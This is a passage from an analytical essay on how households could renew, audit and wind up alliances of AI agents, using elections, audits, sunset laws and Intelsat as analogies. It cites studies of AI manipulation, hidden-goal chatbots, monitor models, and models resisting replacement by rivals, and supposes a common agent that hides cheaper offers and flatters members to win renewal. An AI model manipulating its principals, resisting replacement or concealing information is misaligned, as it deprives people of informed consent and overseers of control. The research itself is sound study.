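Telling a model to be honest may not be enough to prevent this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, with instructions to stay truthful. After one kind of training for elections, a Llama model won about 55 per cent of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. However, the same model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The audiences in both studies were simulated, although El and Zou found that real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

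Selection can have a similar effect without any training, because alliances that fail to renew disappear. Suppose 500 alliances report their results plainly and renew 60 per cent of the time, while another 500 flatter their members and renew 80 per cent of the time. After $n$ renewal dates, the share of surviving alliances that flatter is

$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n+0.6^n}$$

After five renewal dates, or ten years, about 164 flattering alliances and 39 plain ones remain, so the flattering share has grown from 50 to 81 per cent. This happens even if no alliance changes its behaviour. If founders of new alliances copy the survivors, the share will grow further.

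The same process rewards good service if the households can recognise it. Suppose the plain alliances work on finding better contracts, and their members notice and renew 85 per cent of the time. After five renewal dates, the flattering alliances' share falls to about 42 per cent. The direction of selection therefore depends on whether members can tell a better contract from a better message, which is hard if the alliance is their only source of information about both.

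## What would make a renewal count as real consent?

If households learn about the alliance only from the alliance itself, they may renew a bad one as readily as a good one. A vote in favour is then weak evidence of consent, even if every ballot is genuine. Doctors and philosophers have worked out tests for valid consent, and governments have tried ways to protect votes from the people who want to win them. Nobody has tried these safeguards on an alliance of AI agents, so the evidence comes from elections, audits and experiments with chatbots.

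### The usual conditions

In medical ethics, a patient's consent to an operation is valid only if the patient is competent to decide, has the relevant information, understands it, and decides without coercion or manipulation. Many philosophers add that the person must have an acceptable alternative.

The information relevant to a renewal vote includes what the households would pay without the alliance, what suppliers have learned about them, and which powers the common agent has gained since the last vote. These facts are of little help to people who can't interpret them or can't afford to wait. In Forethought's essay on early agreements, Moorhouse writes that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums.

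Moorhouse considers admitting people to very consequential deals only if they show they understand the stakes, but notes that people disagree about how much understanding to require. A test before a renewal vote would be risky because anyone who failed or skipped it would count as silent, and American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. It would be safer to test a small sample of households to see whether the renewal notice is clear. If most of them can't say what the common agent may sign on their behalf, the notice needs rewriting.

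The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it only because they have no acceptable alternative. In her example, Daisy is free to leave her desert city but stays only because she would die in the desert, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city has an electrified fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there and never thinks of leaving. A household that would lose all its records in a lapse may likewise renew voluntarily, because it likes the alliance. But its vote looks the same as that of a neighbour that renews out of fear for its records. An outsider can tell the two apart only if the fallback after a lapse is good enough that the neighbour would vote no.

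### Acceptance that a power produces for itself

Sometimes people sincerely accept a power because that power has taught them to. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if the same power produced the acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle.

Williams thought complaints were an unreliable way to distinguish political rule from mere domination. As *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) recounts, anyone with a grievance can demand a justification, while people "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise" may never ask for one. By this principle, a merged agent gains no legitimacy from winning 95 per cent of the households' votes if it hid rival offers from them.

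One objection is that every institution shapes its members' views. Schools teach children to respect the state that funds the schools, and unions persuade workers that they need a union. Even a good alliance produces its own support by saving people money. If all such acceptance were worthless, no institution could be legitimate. Jacob Levy saw a similar difficulty in strict theories of consent. Aytac (2022) adds in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle tests how people came to hold their beliefs, and that arrangements which dominate nobody can fail it too.

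The objection is convincing only if all influence is alike. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A household that likes the alliance because its bills fell will still like it after learning that this is the reason, but one that learns the agent hid a cheaper offer probably won't.

This test can fail with people who are so attached to the agent that they dismiss whatever they learn. Another approach is to compare their opinions with those that people reach in a fairer process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did this for chatbots, using results from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Researchers measure their opinions before and after.

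In the experiment, 4,088 Americans answered questions about policies from four earlier deliberative polls, and most of them discussed these policies with one of six chatbots. The opinions of those who did tended to shift in the same direction as opinions had in the polls. There was no such pattern among participants who talked to a chatbot about travel instead. Being influenced by an AI system can therefore resemble learning. However, the polls brought people's opinions closer together, and the chatbots did not. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, but no chatbot's future depended on the answers.

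Williams was also writing about states, which can put people in prison. A buying group that anyone can leave in an afternoon coerces nobody, so his principle hardly applies to it. The principle applies much more to a merged agent that runs the heating and holds the only copy of a household's records.

### What a yes vote shows

Suppose that 80 of every 100 alliances serve their principals well. Households renew these good alliances 95 per cent of the time and the bad ones 90 per cent of the time, so 76 good and 18 bad alliances continue. The chance that an alliance is good ($G$) if its households voted yes ($Y$) is

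$$P(G\mid Y)=\frac{0.8\times 0.95}{0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.90}\approx 0.81$$

If an alliance has an 80 per cent chance of being good before the vote, and households renew bad alliances almost as often as good ones, a renewal barely changes that probability. If they renew nearly all good alliances but only 30 per cent of bad ones, a renewal raises it to 93 per cent.

| Good alliances that win renewal | Bad alliances that win renewal | Chance that an alliance is good after a yes vote | Good alliances that lapse, out of 100 alliances |
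|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 4 |
| 60% | 57% | 81% | 32 |
| 95% | 30% | 93% | 4 |

The middle row shows why making renewal harder is not enough. A higher threshold might reduce the renewal rates of both good and bad alliances by about a third. A yes vote would then be no better as evidence, but 32 good alliances would lapse instead of four. A safeguard makes a yes vote more informative only if it reduces the renewal rate of bad alliances by a larger proportion than that of good ones.

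Repeated renewals do not help much either. With rates of 95 and 90 per cent, five yes votes in a row raise the chance that an alliance is good to only 84 per cent. Even that increase depends on each vote being independent evidence, which is doubtful if the same persuasive agent won all five.

Members can consent to a bad alliance, since they may knowingly choose it for its convenience. But if bad alliances win renewal almost as often as good ones, votes hardly depend on performance, and the voters probably lacked the information that valid consent requires.

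### Who words the question and checks the figures

The common agent should not write its own renewal question. Britain's Electoral Commission tests the wording of referendum questions on members of the public. Before Scotland's 2014 referendum, the Scottish government proposed to ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission found that "Do you agree" might lead people towards answering yes, and the government dropped those words.

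An alliance could have an outside body write the renewal question, set the date of the vote and keep the member list. Oregon's Attorney General, for example, writes the ballot titles for citizens' proposals. A 2017 bill in the Oregon Legislative Assembly proposed giving this job to committees of citizens, with the Attorney General taking over if money ran out.

A fair question is of limited use if the figures presented with it are misleading, so someone other than the common agent has to check its results. How this auditor is chosen and paid makes a large difference. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned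 auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

The households could copy this by paying a small levy into a fund that the common agent does not control. The auditor should also compare members' bills with prices from before the alliance existed, as well as with what non-members pay now.

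An honest audit affects the two renewal rates more directly than any other safeguard, because good and bad alliances get different reports. It works only if households read the report, and it favours things that are easy to measure. An auditor can more easily add up electricity bills than judge what a supplier could infer from two years of consumption data.

### Advice from an AI system with no stake

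Each household could also consult an AI adviser that gains nothing from the result. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such an adviser in *LLM Wardens*, a study of 120 people. With an AI system's help, each participant made decisions in four situations, such as which fund to invest in or which job candidate to hire. In two of the four, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. For some participants, a second model read the conversation and could send them private warnings, but it could not block messages or see the first model's reasoning.

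AI systems with hidden goals got their intended decision 65.4 per cent of the time without the adviser and 30.4 per cent of the time with it. The adviser also made people warier of honest AI systems, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice about expected returns as manipulation.

These results are about single decisions, but they roughly indicate how an adviser might affect a renewal vote. If the adviser reduced the renewal rate of bad alliances by the same proportion, it would fall from 90 to about 42 per cent. If the rate for good alliances fell by 8.6 points, about 86 per cent of them would be renewed. A yes vote would then raise the chance that an alliance is good from 80 to 89 per cent, but out of every 100 alliances, 11 good ones would lapse instead of four.

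The adviser may not need to be as capable as the common agent. In simulations with language models playing the users, Wachowiak and colleagues found that manipulation succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without an adviser, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. Households could therefore get much of the benefit from a cheap model. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

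An adviser made by the same company as the common agent may not be independent. Both models in the test on people came from Google, and the adviser still worked. But the researchers gave the manipulator its goal in a prompt that the adviser never received, so the test can't show what happens if both models acquire the same bias in training.

There is some evidence of such biases. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that approved upgrades from their own product line but rejected better models from competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave extra weight to agents of their own kind and discounted outsiders even more. An adviser from the same maker might therefore be too lenient with the common agent, and one from another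 maker might be too harsh.

Changing the maker may also add less independence than it seems to. Hewitt and colleagues tested six chatbots, each from a different company, and found that they had strikingly similar effects on people's opinions. This could mean that all six gave sound information or that they shared the same blind spots. Even an unbiased adviser has to decide what to ask a household and how much each answer counts. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found that small choices of this kind can substantially change the recommendations of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates.

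### Warnings and what people do with them

How an adviser warns people also matters. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. People followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards when they had no warnings, and 53.7 per cent when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did warnings that required a written response.

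People could also flag messages they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never did. People flagged only 4 per cent of the flattering messages, though flattery was the tactic that worked best. So asking the households after a vote whether they felt manipulated would reveal very little.

Labels may not protect people either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which marking recommendations as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce their effect. Labelling a renewal notice as written by the common agent would probably do no more to reduce its influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that people may also recognise that an agent is biased and still follow its advice. A warning system can even make them feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative agent when they should consult someone else.

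Ordinary advice may have little effect on people who have already made up their minds. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. An adviser that only answers questions is therefore unlikely to take over a household's decision, but it may also fail to stop the household from making a mistake.

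### Quiet periods and secret ballots

The alliance could reduce persuasion at its source by banning its agents from campaigning for renewal in the last few weeks before the decision, since the effect of talking to an AI system fades over several months. The ban should cover open conversations first, because Velez and colleagues found that these change far more minds than hidden hints do.

Britain has a similar rule, which bars public bodies from publishing material that promotes either result in the last 28 days before a referendum. In 2016 the government spent about 9 million pounds on a leaflet in favour of staying in the European Union and delivered it to every household before those 28 days began. If the vote date is fixed, an agent could likewise campaign in the week before the ban starts.

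A complete ban would also hurt good alliances, which need to tell their members that a vote is coming. Unions in Iowa survived largely because they telephoned so many workers. The outside body could send the reminders instead, along with one statement for renewal and one against. This would probably help separate good alliances from bad ones, but nobody has measured how much.

Secret ballots protect voters from reprisals. In Chile, landowners could see how their workers voted until a 1958 reform introduced an official ballot paper. Baland and Robinson (2008) found in *Land and Power* that, after the reform, support for right-wing parties fell most where many workers depended on landowners. If the common agent decides who gets the best delivery slots or a cash advance, some households may similarly vote yes to stay on good terms with it.

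For the households, the main difficulty is keeping their votes secret from their own delegates. A delegate that reads a household's messages could tell the common agent how that household is likely to vote, so the households would need to vote outside the alliance's systems. The outside body can record who has voted without recording how, so that it knows whom to remind. The housing company with 2,000 votes should vote openly, since its tenants have a right to know what it did in their name. Secrecy does not protect members against a misleading report, or against a fallback that punishes them all at once.

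### A panel of members

Few households will study a renewal for a week, but a random sample of them could do it for the rest. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review worked this way. Following a proposal by the communication scholar John Gastil, the state tried it in 2010 and made it permanent the next year. Each panel of 20 to 24 voters, representative of the state, spent four or five days on one ballot measure. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, describes how the panels heard both sides and questioned witnesses they chose from a list. Each panel then wrote a page of findings and arguments, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to all voters.

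In 2010, a panel studied a proposal for longer minimum sentences, including 25 years for certain repeated sex crimes. In September polls, 67 to 73 per cent of voters favoured the proposal, but the panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3 after hearing about consequences that even the proposal's supporters had not fully considered. In an experiment, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters who leaned against the proposal, though it still passed.

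Knobloch and colleagues report that, two years later, about half of Oregon's voters read the panels' statements, and roughly two thirds of those readers found them helpful. In an experiment with 400 voters, those who read a statement correctly answered twice as many factual questions as those who read nothing. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* pooled results for 13 panels in several states and found that their statements informed voters better than official guides did. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally.

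But the gains were modest overall. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) reanalysed the same 13 experiments, with 10,872 voters, and found slightly smaller gains among ethnic minorities and some income groups. According to an abstract in The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, voters on average were unsure about such panels or tended to distrust them, but the panels' statements informed people largely regardless of trust. Gastil adds that nobody can show that voters reached better judgements, because no neutral authority can say which judgements are better.

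A panel would also give an alliance the comparison that Williams's principle requires. If 80 per cent of the households vote to renew but only six of 24 panel members favour it after a week of hearing independent evidence, much of the support probably depends on the other households not having heard that evidence. But a panel of 24 is small enough that, even if 60 per cent of all households would favour renewal after the same week of study, a random panel would have about a one in five chance of having no majority for it. The panel should therefore advise the households and leave the decision to them.

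Paying 24 people 150 euros a day for five days costs a manageable 18,000 euros, or 1.80 euros per household. The money has to be available before a dispute begins. Otherwise, whoever controls the budget could cancel an unwelcome panel. Under Public.Law's *ORS 250.149*, Oregon's commission must determine at least four months before each general election whether it can afford to hold panels.

### A trial outside the alliance

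People who have spent years in an alliance may not know what life without it is like. A trial period would let some of them find out before the vote. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The participants were somewhat happier without it and used it much less after the experiment ended, which suggests that many had been using it more than they wanted to.

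An outside body could pick 500 of the 10,000 households at random and, with their consent, have them buy electricity alone for three months. At the earlier prices of 980 euros a year for members and 1,100 for non-members, each would pay about 30 euros more, so compensating all 500 would cost about 15,000 euros. The trial would show whether households can take their records with them, which is hard to verify otherwise. If the 500 reported that leaving was easy, a bad alliance that survives because people fear the fallback would lose votes.

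A trial can't show what would happen if the whole alliance ended, because the rest of it continues. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem. American students wanted an average of 59 dollars to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid an average of 28 dollars for everyone to leave, themselves included. Likewise, the 500 households would pay the raised price for non-members and not see the lower price that might return if the alliance ended. A supplier could also offer these households an unusually low price to make the alliance look unnecessary, so the outside body should keep their names confidential.

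### Annulling a renewal

If the other safeguards fail, the households could still undo a renewal afterwards. Moorhouse proposes impartial ways to void deals when a party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. His proposal concerns long-term deals about the resources of a future with advanced AI, but it also suits renewals. Courts can already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or gross unfairness, but these rules cover only extreme cases, and poor judgement alone is not enough.

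Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for annulment, but sees that someone has to separate real mistakes from mere regret. Suppose a household votes to renew, and electricity prices then fall unexpectedly. It may regret its vote, but it made no mistake. But if the common agent already had a cheaper offer in the week of the vote and withheld it, the household was mistaken about something it could have known. To tell these cases apart, a tribunal would need a record, kept by someone other than the agent, of what the agent knew and what it told each household before the vote.

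The tribunal would also have to decide how much misconduct justifies repeating a vote. In 2016, Austria's constitutional court reviewed a presidential election decided by about 31,000 votes, in which officials had broken the rules for handling some 78,000 postal votes. Nobody proved that anyone had changed a vote, but the court ordered a new election because the number of affected ballots was large enough to change the result. The same candidate won again by a wider margin. An alliance could adopt the same standard and repeat a vote whenever misleading messages reached more households than the margin of victory. The standard should also apply if a supplier's false claims led the alliance to lapse.

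If a tribunal annulled half of bad alliances' renewals and 2 per cent of good ones', the chance that a surviving alliance is good would rise from 81 to 89 per cent. The risk of annulment might also deter manipulation, since an agent would gain less from a renewal it could later lose. We do not know whether real tribunals would be this accurate. Moorhouse hopes AI systems could help judges, and suggests that parties might agree in advance to let a future model decide whether their deal was ill-judged. If that model and the common agent had the same maker, the problem of the biased adviser would arise again.

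Annulment is hardest on outsiders who relied on the vote. A supplier may have bought two years of electricity in advance, and a lender may have paid for batteries. If they think a tribunal could cancel everything, they will charge more or refuse to deal with the alliance. Moorhouse's proposal to cap how much people can commit in early deals suggests a compromise. For the first six months after a renewal, the common agent could sign only contracts that the households can end at a known price. Anyone challenging the vote would have to do so within that time.

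## Who should renew, how often, and what should happen on lapse?

Even well-informed households need a rule for reaching a decision when ten thousand answers are due and many never arrive. The founding terms also have to set how often to ask the households and what happens if the decision is no. Similar questions have arisen for British town centres, American state agencies and an international satellite network, though these cases are again only analogies for the households' situation.

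### Leaving alone or ending together

The nearest existing model may be the business improvement district, where firms in an area, often a town centre, pay for extra services such as cleaning and security. According to *Business Improvement Districts*, a British government guide, a district ends automatically for all its firms after five years unless they approve a new term in a ballot. If they approve one, every eligible firm has to pay, however it voted.

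Districts have a good reason to decide collectively. A shop that stopped paying would still have a clean street outside, so many shops might leave even if they wanted the cleaning to continue. A buying group can deny its discount to households that leave, so it has less need to keep unwilling members. But if households only renew individually, each may choose to stay in an alliance that all of them would be better off without, for example if the alliance drives up prices for non-members.

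Each household could therefore vote on whether the alliance should continue, and say separately whether it wants to stay if it does. The alliance would end for everyone if enough households voted against continuing. Otherwise, only the households that chose to leave would do so.

The alliance also needs a rule for households that don't answer. Suppose again that 6,400 vote yes, 600 vote no and 3,000 don't answer, and that this is enough to renew the alliance. If the silent households drop out at once, the alliance loses the electricity discount, which requires 7,000 homes. If they stay in on the old terms, the alliance is relying on tacit consent. A compromise would keep them in existing contracts but bar the common agent from signing new ones for them. The alliance would then have until the electricity contract ends to get 600 of the 3,000 to say yes.

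### When some departures cause others

Individual lapses can destroy an alliance that nobody wanted to end. Suppose each household saves one euro a year for every 100 members, so each saves 100 euros when all 10,000 belong. The households also dislike sharing their data. The amount they would pay to avoid it is spread evenly from almost nothing to 90 euros a year, so they all gain from membership. If 500 households forget to renew, the others save 95 euros each and still have no reason to leave.

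If 1,500 forget, the remaining 8,500 save only 85 euros each. About 470 of them care more than that about their data, so they leave at the next opportunity. The saving drops to about 80 euros, some 450 more leave, and so on. If $N$ households remember to renew and $N$ is below 9,000, the membership $n$ changes from one round to the next by

$$n_{k+1}=N\times\frac{n_k/100}{90}=\frac{N}{9{,}000}\,n_k$$

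With $N=8{,}500$, the alliance loses 5.6 per cent of its members each round until nobody is left. Forgetfulness does no lasting harm up to 1,000 households, but beyond that it ends the alliance. A delegate that foresees this may leave in the first round, which would turn a slow decline into something like a bank run.

Conditional renewal would help. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter collect pledges only if a project reaches its target, and a household could similarly renew on condition that the alliance keeps at least a certain size. The outside body that runs the vote would start with everyone who answered yes, remove households whose minimum is above the total, and recount until no more drop out. This finds the largest group whose members all accept its size, and lets the body work out the cascade before anyone has left. In the example, the body would see that 8,500 renewals lead to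 collapse and that 500 more would save the alliance, while there was still time to send reminders.

### A majority of whom?

A business improvement district needs a majority of the votes cast, both by number and by rateable value, an official estimate of what each property would cost to rent. This stops small shops and the department stores that would pay most of the levy from imposing it on each other.

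British BIDs' *Review of Business Improvement Districts 2023* (2023), a joint report by four bodies that represent or support the districts, counts 947 first and renewal ballots since 2004, of which 93 failed. Average turnout was only 44.9 per cent, although the report treats the result as proof of strong support. In successful votes for a second, third or fourth term, roughly 35 to 38 per cent of all eligible votes were in favour. If the law had required a majority of everyone eligible to vote, as Iowa does for its unions, most of these districts would probably have ended.

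It is hard to say how many of those endings would have been mistakes. A firm that resents the levy has a reason to vote no, so firms that don't vote may often not mind it much. Some districts also estimate that about a fifth of the ballot papers get lost in the post.

Under a rule requiring a majority of all eligible votes, Colmore BID, a district in central Birmingham, would have won its 2018 renewal ballot but lost its 2024 one, even though the share of voters in favour had grown. In 2018, 96 per cent of voters said yes on a turnout of 64 per cent, so about 61 per cent of all eligible votes were in favour. In 2024, 98 per cent said yes, but turnout was 46 per cent, so the share of eligible votes in favour fell to about 45 per cent.

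Some rules set a minimum turnout instead. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, recommends against this. A minimum turnout, like Florida's new rule for union elections, rewards opponents who stay at home. In the commission's example, opponents who make up 5 per cent of the electorate can stay at home and defeat a proposal that 48 per cent support.

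Requiring a minimum number of yes votes avoids this problem, because a no vote never helps the yes side reach the minimum. Britain used such a rule in 1979, when a plan for a Scottish assembly needed yes votes from 40 per cent of the electorate. The plan won 51.6 per cent of the votes cast but failed because those yes votes came from only 33 per cent of the electorate.

| Rule | Households: 64% yes, 6% no | Birmingham district, 2024: 45% yes, 1% no | Scotland, 1979: 33% yes, 31% no |
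|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The same, if at least half vote | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The same, if at least 40% of all members vote yes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Majority of all members | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two thirds of all members | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The Venice Commission accepts a minimum share of yes votes only for matters of fundamental constitutional importance, partly because a high minimum can make change too difficult. Its advice mostly concerns proposals to change the law, where a failed vote leaves things as they are. Under a sunset clause, the same threshold makes it difficult for the alliance to continue. Founders may accept that if they want members' failure to vote to count against renewal, but they should decide how heavily.

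The approval threshold should depend on how the vote affects people who did not take part. If households that don't vote only keep their old contracts, a majority of votes cast seems enough. If the agent can go on signing for them, a 40 per cent minimum would be reasonable for a buying group, and a majority of all members for an agent that runs their heating or holds all their records. Requiring two thirds adds little protection and gives a large member more leverage from refusing. If the housing company with 2,000 votes said no, a majority of all members would require yes votes from 63 per cent of the other households, while a two-thirds rule would require 83 per cent. Whenever not voting counts against renewal, the outside body also has to keep the member list up to date, because a household that moved away last year would otherwise count as a no vote.

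### How long should a term last?

Frequent reviews take time and money, but rare ones leave a bad alliance in place longer. We can balance the two with a simple model. Suppose each review costs a household $c$ euros and reviews happen every $T$ years. Good alliances go bad at a yearly rate $h$, and a bad one costs the household $L$ euros a year. Each review catches a bad alliance with probability $p$.

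An alliance that goes bad at a random moment does so, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the next one is $T/2$ years away. The households need $1/p$ reviews on average to catch it, and each one after the first adds another $T$ years. The average time spent in a bad alliance is therefore

$$\frac{T}{2}+\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)T=T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Adding the cost of the reviews gives a yearly cost of about

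$$\frac{c}{T}+hLT\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first part falls as $T$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{hL\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

Suppose an agent manages most of a household's spending. A review costs the household 20 euros, including the time it takes to read the report. One good alliance in ten goes bad each year ($h=0.1$), and a bad one costs 1,000 euros a year.

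| Chance that a review catches a bad alliance | Best interval | Yearly cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 months | 63 euros |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 110 euros |
| 10% | 53 days | 276 euros |

For a simple buying group, where a bad alliance might cost 60 euros a year, perfect reviews should happen about every two and a half years. The households' two-year term is close to this.

The quality of the reviews matters more than the interval between them. With perfect reviews, holding one every year instead of every 7.6 months raises the cost only from 63 to 70 euros. If reviews catch only one bad alliance in ten, the households would do better to improve them than to vote every 53 days. Raising the detection rate $p$ to one half would save each household 166 euros a year, far more than the 1.80 euros that a panel of members would cost it.

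The model assumes that a bad alliance stays bad until a review catches it, that the households then replace it at once with a good one, and that the alliance is bad for only a short part of its life. Its most doubtful assumption is that every review is a fresh chance to catch a bad alliance. If half of all bad alliances lose their first review and the other half hide the evidence so well that they never lose one, later reviews will catch none, however often the households vote. Frequent votes may also lower $p$, since people examine requests less carefully when they get many of them.

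As $p$ approaches zero, the number of votes the formula gives keeps rising, and so does their cost. This can't be right, because a bad alliance never costs the household more than 1,000 euros a year. Catching one brings ten good years on average, worth 10,000 euros. So even when an alliance is certain to be bad, a 20-euro review is worth holding only if it has at least a one in 500 chance of catching it. Below that, more frequent votes only add to the expense.

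Reviews can also end good alliances. If each review does so with probability $m$, and a mistaken lapse costs the household $M$ euros, the cost of a review rises from $c$ to about $c+mM$. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken lapse that costs 400 euros, the cost of a review rises from 20 to 40 euros. If reviews catch every bad alliance, the best interval between them then grows from 7.6 to 10.7 months. If they catch only one in ten, the best schedule under the formula is still nearly five reviews a year, which would give a good alliance about a 22 per cent chance of ending by mistake within the year.

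Reviews take fewer resources if many alliances share the same reviewers. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over 12 years, an average of 22 every two years, so a single team can review them in turn.

Later terms could also be longer than the first. Colorado gives a new agency at most 10 years and an existing one up to 15 more, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*. British BIDs suggest longer terms or lighter rules for districts that have already won a renewal, and complain that the ballot takes up the last year of every term. The people who run the districts have an interest in fewer ballots, but a year is a large part of a five-year term. For an alliance of AI agents, a good record justifies a longer term only if the agents are still much the same. If a merger doubled the rate at which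 alliances go bad, the best interval between perfect reviews would drop from 7.6 to 5.4 months.

### Terms that nobody can renew

If renewal votes are almost as likely to keep bad alliances as good ones, founders might prefer a term that no vote can extend. The common agent would then have nothing to gain from flattering the households before a vote or removing silent ones from the list. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board similarly serve a single eight-year term, so they can't earn another by pleasing governments. A non-renewable term would also end any powers that an alliance had gradually gained without anyone objecting.

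The same rule would end good alliances. Ten thousand households would have to find one another again, and a new agent would have to learn what they need. If this took three months and each household meanwhile paid the non-members' price of 1,100 euros a year instead of 980, they would pay about 300,000 euros more in total. The agents would also lose the prospect of renewal, which gives them a reason to cooperate until the end of the term.

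A successor may also be the old alliance under another name. This is especially easy with software, because the operator could copy the agent's model and memory, rename the copy and invite all the former members the next morning. Founders could borrow a test from the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 24-34-104*). If the legislature re-creates an abolished agency within a year "with substantially the same powers, duties, and functions", the agency continues. An alliance could use the same test for the opposite purpose, to bar a successor that is substantially the same as the old one.

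An outsider would have to apply the test, which would be hard because a new model trained on the old agent's records might behave much like it without sharing any of its code. A safer approach would also keep the old agent from passing on its member list, give every household its own records, and let several operators compete for the new contract. If most households still chose the old operator, a ban would mainly deprive them of what they wanted.

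A better compromise may be to apply the non-renewable term only to the common agent and its operator. The alliance could keep its members, batteries and contracts, subject to ordinary renewal votes, while a different operator took over every six years or so. The European Central Bank similarly continues when its board members leave. The households would lose some of what the old agent had learned.

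### Interim terms that last until someone replaces them

Founders may also adopt temporary terms and promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Eleven countries and their partners did something like this in 1964 when they set up Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains the bargain behind Intelsat. The United States had by far the best technology and wanted a quick agreement. It started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return, the Europeans got a promise of new negotiations later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller.

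The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent terms in a report by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of that report. The members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement would stay in force until the new terms took effect.

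The conference opened on time, but the permanent agreements took effect only in February 1973, three years late. The delay suited the United States, which had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. Still, the new terms capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition until 1979. The United Nations has never held the review conference that its Charter provided for, although there, too, the old rules stayed in force in the meantime. One likely reason for the difference is that Intelsat's members had agreed on who would write the report and call the conference, and when.

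Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a draft treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Member countries would develop AGI together and stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The treaty's terms would be interim, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a reason for interim terms: the first AGI project might grow into a world government, so its founders should not fix its rules for good.

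The draft treaty has no provision for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep 52 per cent of the votes, enough to block any new terms that required an amendment, because amendments need two thirds. If the terms lapsed instead, the limits on training outside the project might end just as the technology became most dangerous. The proposal gives the leaders of every founding member access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, but using them to speed up negotiations would be drastic. The gap is perhaps unsurprising, since the note is, by its own account, a work in progress and many of its details are likely to be wrong.

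Intelsat's timetable may also work less well for AGI. Its members expected the strongest country's lead to shrink, whereas Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI might grow, so the other members could have much less to bargain with five years after AGI. A safer fallback would let the project keep running its existing systems but not train more capable ones until the members agreed on permanent terms. Everyone would then lose something from delay, but nobody would have to shut down a system that hospitals or power grids depend on.

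### Winding up

The households need a similar arrangement for the period after a failed vote, to avoid the sudden gap in government that Madison feared. Under the *Texas Sunset Act*, an abolished agency normally keeps its full powers for a year while it winds up, then must stop all activity. Colorado's rule is similar, but licences the agency issues during that year expire when the year ends, and people who paid for a longer term get a partial refund. Colorado's advisory committees, which run no services, end on the sunset date itself.

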